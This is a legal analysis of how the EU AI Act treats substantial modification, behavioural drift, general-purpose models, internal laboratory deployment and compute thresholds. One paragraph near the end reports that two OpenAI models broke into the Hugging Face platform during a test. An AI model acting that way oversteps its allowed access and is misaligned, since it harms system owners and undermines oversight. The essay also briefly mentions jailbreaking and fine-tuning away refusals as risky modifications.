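They argue that the Blue Guide's test does not fit drift, because the Commission wrote it for separate events such as firmware updates. Drift is a process, so there is no particular update to examine. The system may have moved outside the range of behaviour that the risk assessment covered, but it is unclear whether anyone has made the product available again when the same installation behaves differently. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework and think Article 3(23) only partly resolves it.

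This criticism of the Guide is convincing, but the AI Act handles the problem better than the critics allow. Article 43(4) resolves the puzzle about making the product available again, because it applies even when the same deployer keeps using the same system. For systems that continue to learn, the provider also sets limits in advance under this paragraph. A company can then check at any later date whether the system is still within those limits, instead of looking for the event that changed it. This is as easy for continuous change as for a patch, provided the company can measure the behaviour in question.

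The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to observe them continuously through a post-market monitoring system, which Article 3(25) defines as collecting and reviewing experience from use to find any need for immediate correction. Deployers must monitor too and, where relevant, report back. If the Toronto company found that its recruitment agent had begun to favour two universities, it could erase the memory and return the agent to its assessed state.

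Under the Guide, the assessment comes before the changed product goes on sale, but with drift the modified system is already ranking applicants when somebody notices. The company can then suspend it or restore the old version, but it is too late to assess the change before use. Responsibility is also hard to assign. Article 25(1)(b) applies to someone who makes a modification, and a manager who merely accepts and rejects candidates has hardly modified the agent, even if those choices caused the drift. The provider designed the memory and should be responsible for it, though the Act has no express rule on this.

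Measuring drift is the more serious problem. Nannini and colleagues argue that without records of an agent's tools, memory and rules at each point in time, a provider cannot tell normal variation from real drift. They recommend regular snapshots of all three, automatic alerts when behaviour moves too far from the assessed baseline, and a written procedure for deciding whether a change meets Article 3(23). They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently go on the EU market. That timing is wrong, because the high-risk rules had not begun to apply in April 2026 and the Omnibus has since postponed them. But the reasoning holds for the new dates, because a provider needs to know whether its agent is still within its limits to show that it complies.

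A system's behaviour can change even though nobody has altered it and it has learned nothing. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another, from a different vendor, uses those scores to set how sensitive its alarms are on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its scores under a plan it declared in advance, so this is not a substantial modification. The alarms may then perform worse because the scores they depend on have a different meaning. The alarm vendor has changed nothing and would probably find out only through monitoring.

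### Guidelines and the Cyber Resilience Act

The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* page requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the practical implementation of the rules on substantial modification, but sets no deadline. A new item in the same list, on the overlap with product laws, has a deadline of 1 August 2027. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the Commission had issued the guidelines on substantial modification. The May draft on high-risk AI does not provide them, since it deals only with classification (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

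The closest thing to an official answer is in another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software. It defines a substantial modification as a change after supply that affects compliance with the essential requirements or alters the intended purpose, and the AI Act's definition has the same structure. The text of the Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced on Springlex (2024), also refers to minor security or functionality updates that are not substantial modifications.

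The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act made risk part of the test again. According to CERRE, the question under the draft is whether an update introduces new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Relevant factors include whether the update opens new routes for an attack and whether it changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. This test is much closer to the Blue Guide than to the wording of the Act's definition. The final guidance is also not binding. The Commission published it on 27 July 2026, with substantial modification among its topics and 67 practical examples in all, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

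If the Commission read the AI Act in the same way, the CV company could replace its model without a new assessment whenever it could show that the risk had not risen. A shared reading would avoid giving the same term two meanings for AI systems that fall under both laws. For a recruitment tool, the main duties under the two laws would begin only nine days apart, in December 2027. But cybersecurity requirements are almost entirely about risk, so a risk test is a reasonable way to check compliance with them. The AI Act also requires documentation, logs and human oversight, which an update can damage without measurably increasing risk. The Commission could usefully borrow the method, with its list of factors and worked examples, but the risk test itself would allow changes like the missing explanation screen without a new assessment.

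## Where the product concepts fit general-purpose AI models poorly

The CV company licensed the general-purpose model inside its tool rather than training it. The model can also draft letters, translate and write computer code. Applying product law requires knowing what a product is for, who first supplied it and whether it has since become a new product, which are all harder to establish for the model than for the tool. Most of the official answers are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

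### A model without an intended purpose

Safety rules for a toaster can be specific because a toaster has a known use. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act took the same approach and sorted AI systems largely by intended purpose. But a general-purpose model has no particular purpose, since the same model can rank job applicants in one product and write birthday poems in another. The proposed rules therefore applied to the company that built the hiring product but largely not to the model's developer, although only the developer knew what data had gone into the model. This gap became hard to ignore in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT while the Parliament and the Council were still working on the proposal.

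Under the chapter they added, developers must document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models do not have to provide the documentation, so a CV company that builds on one has to rely on public information. The chapter also covers *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause in any product that uses them. Developers of such models, open-source or not, must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

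The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models classifies them by what they can do, and the main measure is *training compute*, the number of basic arithmetic operations used in training. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even at 10²⁴ operations, because its task is too narrow. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable and poses systemic risk. The developer can contest this presumption, but not by citing its safeguards, which in the Commission's view reduce the risk without changing the model's category. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but a developer cannot change a model's training compute by rewriting its instructions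 for use.

### Ranking CVs with a general chatbot

Purpose matters again once someone turns the model into a system. Under Article 25(1)(c), someone who repurposes a system for a high-risk use becomes its provider, and this provision expressly covers general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

Suppose that in 2028 the Polish employer cancels its subscription to the CV tool, uploads the job applications to a general chatbot and asks for a ranking. Who counts as the provider depends largely on how the developer has described the chatbot. In its draft guidelines on high-risk classification, the European Commission considers a system presented as suitable for almost anything to be intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently excludes them. If the developer has presented the chatbot this way without excluding those uses, the chatbot would be high-risk, the developer would be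 its provider and the employer would only be a deployer.

Most developers will want to avoid this, since they would have to assess the chatbot for a long list of sensitive uses. They can exclude those uses in the terms of service, but the Commission does not accept the exclusion if the developer's examples or advertising promote them.

If the developer properly excludes recruitment from the chatbot's intended purpose, Article 25(1)(c) can make the employer the provider. But the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider writes, so an employer that simply types in a request has arguably misused the chatbot without changing its purpose. The case for treating the employer as the provider is stronger if it gives its recruiters a standing prompt, scoring criteria and instructions, because it has then described a new purpose itself.

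An employer that becomes the provider has little chance of complying. It would need technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software whose inner workings it has never seen. The developer need not help if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The documentation for companies that build on the model doesn't help either, because the employer has only opened an account. In effect, the rule bars the employer from ranking CVs with this chatbot. That may be good for applicants, since nobody has tested the chatbot for this use. But an HR department would more easily understand a plain ban on using a system for excluded high-risk purposes than a rule that turns the employer into a software provider.

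### Supply through an interface or another product

Placing a product on the market normally involves some transfer, but many customers never receive the model they pay for. Their software sends text to the developer's servers through an *application programming interface* (API) and gets text back. Recital 97 of the Act lists APIs, along with software libraries, downloads and physical copies, as ways of placing a model on the market. The European Commission adds cloud services, copies on a customer's own infrastructure, and chatbots and mobile apps that contain the model. Each counts if it is the first time the model is made available in the EU. Most of the doubt that remains about hosted systems therefore doesn't apply to models.

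Some developers offer a model only inside their own AI system, such as a chatbot. Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market when the developer supplies that system or puts it into service. Otherwise, the developer could avoid the Act's whole chapter on models.

The Commission also covers models that reach the EU through another company. Suppose the CV company in Toronto licenses its model from a Californian developer that has never sold anything in Europe. The model is placed on the EU market when the CV tool is, and the Californian developer is its provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, including in other companies' systems. If it has excluded that use, the Toronto company is the provider of the model as well as the tool, and would have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen. The rule gives every model used in the EU a provider,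 but that provider may be unable to meet its obligations. The CV company should check the licence for such an exclusion before signing.

### Models used only inside a laboratory

The last example on the Commission's list involves no customer. A model counts as placed on the market if its developer's own use of it is essential to something the developer offers to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. This follows from recital 97, which exempts a developer's own model only if neither is the case. A developer that screens its own job applicants in Dublin with an unreleased model is therefore covered, but one that uses the model to tidy up meeting notes probably is not.

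The more important case is a powerful model that a laboratory uses to write code and help build its next model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines whether the Act covers such uses. Laboratories often use their most capable models before anyone else can. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

The main argument against covering models used only internally is the wording of Article 2. The article applies to developers who place models on the market, and mentions putting into service only for systems. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo's most persuasive reply relies on recital 97. He argues that a laboratory has little use for a bare model, so it connects the model to tools, code and computing power, which makes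 it part of a system. When the laboratory puts that system into service for its own use, the model counts as placed on the market under that recital. Otherwise, Pistillo argues, the Act would cover weaker AI used internally but not the strongest.

A laboratory might also rely on the exemption for AI developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets this exemption by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates scientific research, done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, from research aimed at products. On this reading, a model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be exempt, but a model that helps build the next commercial model would not.

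Pistillo's reading is reasonable, but it depends heavily on a recital rather than an article. A laboratory could also reply that its coding assistant is not *essential* to any product. That is hard to believe if AI writes most of the company's code. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that AI writes about 90% of the code there. The reply is more convincing for a model that the laboratory only experiments with. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that only staff in San Francisco use, since the relevant definitions refer to the EU market and to own use in the EU.

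Kwon and Casper trace the problem to three assumptions that AI laws inherited from product regulation: development ends before deployment begins, the risk comes from outside use, and duties start at market entry. But an internal model can do useful work while the laboratory is still training it, and no customer or competitor sees it. They also point out that developers who follow the EU's code of practice must send a detailed report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for models, when they place a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the office mainly receives a general description of the company's safety processes and reports of serious incidents. On Pistillo's reading, the detailed report should be due for internal models too, but the office would first have to know that the model exists.

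The gap is smaller for models that a developer intends to release. If they pose systemic risk, the developer must assess the risks during development too. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ operations, so the notice can be due before training ends. It is harder to apply these duties to a laboratory that never plans a release, because it may not be a provider.

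Supervisors depend heavily on what companies disclose. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

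### When a changed model gets a new provider

Under product law, a large enough change to a product creates a new product, even if the original manufacturer makes the change. For models, the European Commission treats the developer's changes differently from everyone else's. A model's *lifecycle* begins with the large pre-training run, in which it acquires its general abilities. Any later training by the developer, or on the developer's behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release.

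The Commission's lifecycle approach suits AI models better than the Guide's test, because developers retrain, compress and merge models so often that it is hard to tell where one ends and the next begins. A developer gains little by treating a heavily retrained model as the old one, since it must still keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously. The exception is models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, whose developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies that date to the model's whole lifecycle, so a developer could make a July 2025 model far more capable in 2026 and still claim the 2027 deadline.

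When a company modifies someone else's model, the Commission starts from the Blue Guide's idea that an important change can make a product new. The company becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

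For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁵. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of a general threshold instead. The general threshold is 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for others.

| Original model | Line if the modifier knows the original compute | Line if it can neither know nor estimate it |
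|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁵ operations, systemic risk | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 × 10²⁴ operations, no systemic risk | 2 × 10²⁴ | about 3.3 × 10²² |

The fallback is six times stricter in the first example and sixty times stricter in the second. A company that modifies the larger model with 10²⁵ operations becomes the new provider only if it can't work out the original figure. The company therefore has a good reason to ask the developer for that figure, but the developer may not answer.

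A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier must also meet the duties for such models.

The CV company will probably never come near the threshold for a legally new model, even if it trains its licensed model on a million applications. But that training could still be a substantial modification of its tool under Article 3(23). The company would then need a new conformity assessment for the tool, even though the underlying model is legally the same.

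The one-third threshold relies on compute, which measures the size of a modification rather than its effect. Training a model to stop refusing requests for help with cyberattacks may make it much more dangerous while using only a tiny fraction of the original compute. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes an alternative by Hacker and Holweg, who sort modifications by kind. Minor fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) and changes to a model's standing instructions would be insubstantial. Heavier fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking (bypassing a model's safeguards) would be substantial. This approach would catch more of the dangerous small changes, but people would have to argue about which fine-tuning was minor.

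The Commission's measure is easier to use because a company can calculate it before starting work. It also avoids imposing duties designed for large developers on the many small businesses that adapt models. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would then meet the threshold and described the threshold as mainly forward-looking.

The threshold of one-third of the original compute is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the removal of safeguards as a significant change in systemic risk. But in its FAQ, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed that threshold, which sounds like a fixed rule. It would be better to keep the threshold as the normal test and name a few changes, such as deliberately removing safeguards, that make a modifier a provider regardless of the compute used.

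### The code of practice and the AI Office

As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. These models also need no conformity assessment or CE marking. Developers can instead follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Following the code does not give a presumption of conformity. The European Commission describes it as a temporary but straightforward way to demonstrate compliance. If a developer signs, the Commission will focus on whether it follows the code, and may take its commitments into account when setting a fine. Developers who don't sign must explain how they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more questions.

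A code is a reasonable substitute while methods for testing advanced models are still inconsistent, as the Commission expected them to be at first. Its weakness is that it leaves a lot to the developers, whereas a toymaker cannot choose the size of the cylinder used to test for small parts. As Kwon and Casper note, signatories define their own risk levels and decide which risks are acceptable. They also judge largely for themselves whether a model has changed enough to need an updated report.

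The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on models since 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU.

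The AI Office also supervises many systems built on these models. The Act as first adopted gave it this role when the same provider had developed both the model and the system. In recital 31 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council extend the role to cases where the two developers are different companies in the same group, with exceptions, for instance where a sector has its own supervisor. If a sister company of the model's developer launched a rival CV tool, the AI Office would normally supervise it. A national authority would still supervise the Toronto company, even if both tools used the same model and treated older applicants equally badly.

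This split makes sense because the AI Office already knows the model, and because a company group cannot change its supervisor by moving the product to a subsidiary. But a national authority that suspects that the rival tool discriminates has to ask the AI Office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will. When the authority investigates the Toronto company, it can ask the office to obtain the model's documentation from the developer.

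### The case for familiar concepts

The main argument for continuing to refer to the Blue Guide, despite the many special rules for models, is legal certainty, which the European Commission gives as an aim of its guidelines. A developer that opens an API to European customers knows that it has placed its model on the market, that it is the provider and that its duties apply. Its lawyers can also use the Guide to interpret terms the Act doesn't define. Pistillo does this for "commercial activity", which the Guide explains as providing goods in a business-related context.

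This argument is convincing for models that customers can use, though much of the certainty comes from the Commission's additions, such as the one-third threshold, which nobody could have worked out from the Guide. The argument is much less convincing for models used only internally. California's 2025 law on advanced AI refers to internal use directly and requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks. The law does not define how "extensive" the use must be for some of its duties to apply, but a laboratory there does not have to work out whether it has placed on the market a model that it never supplied to anyone.
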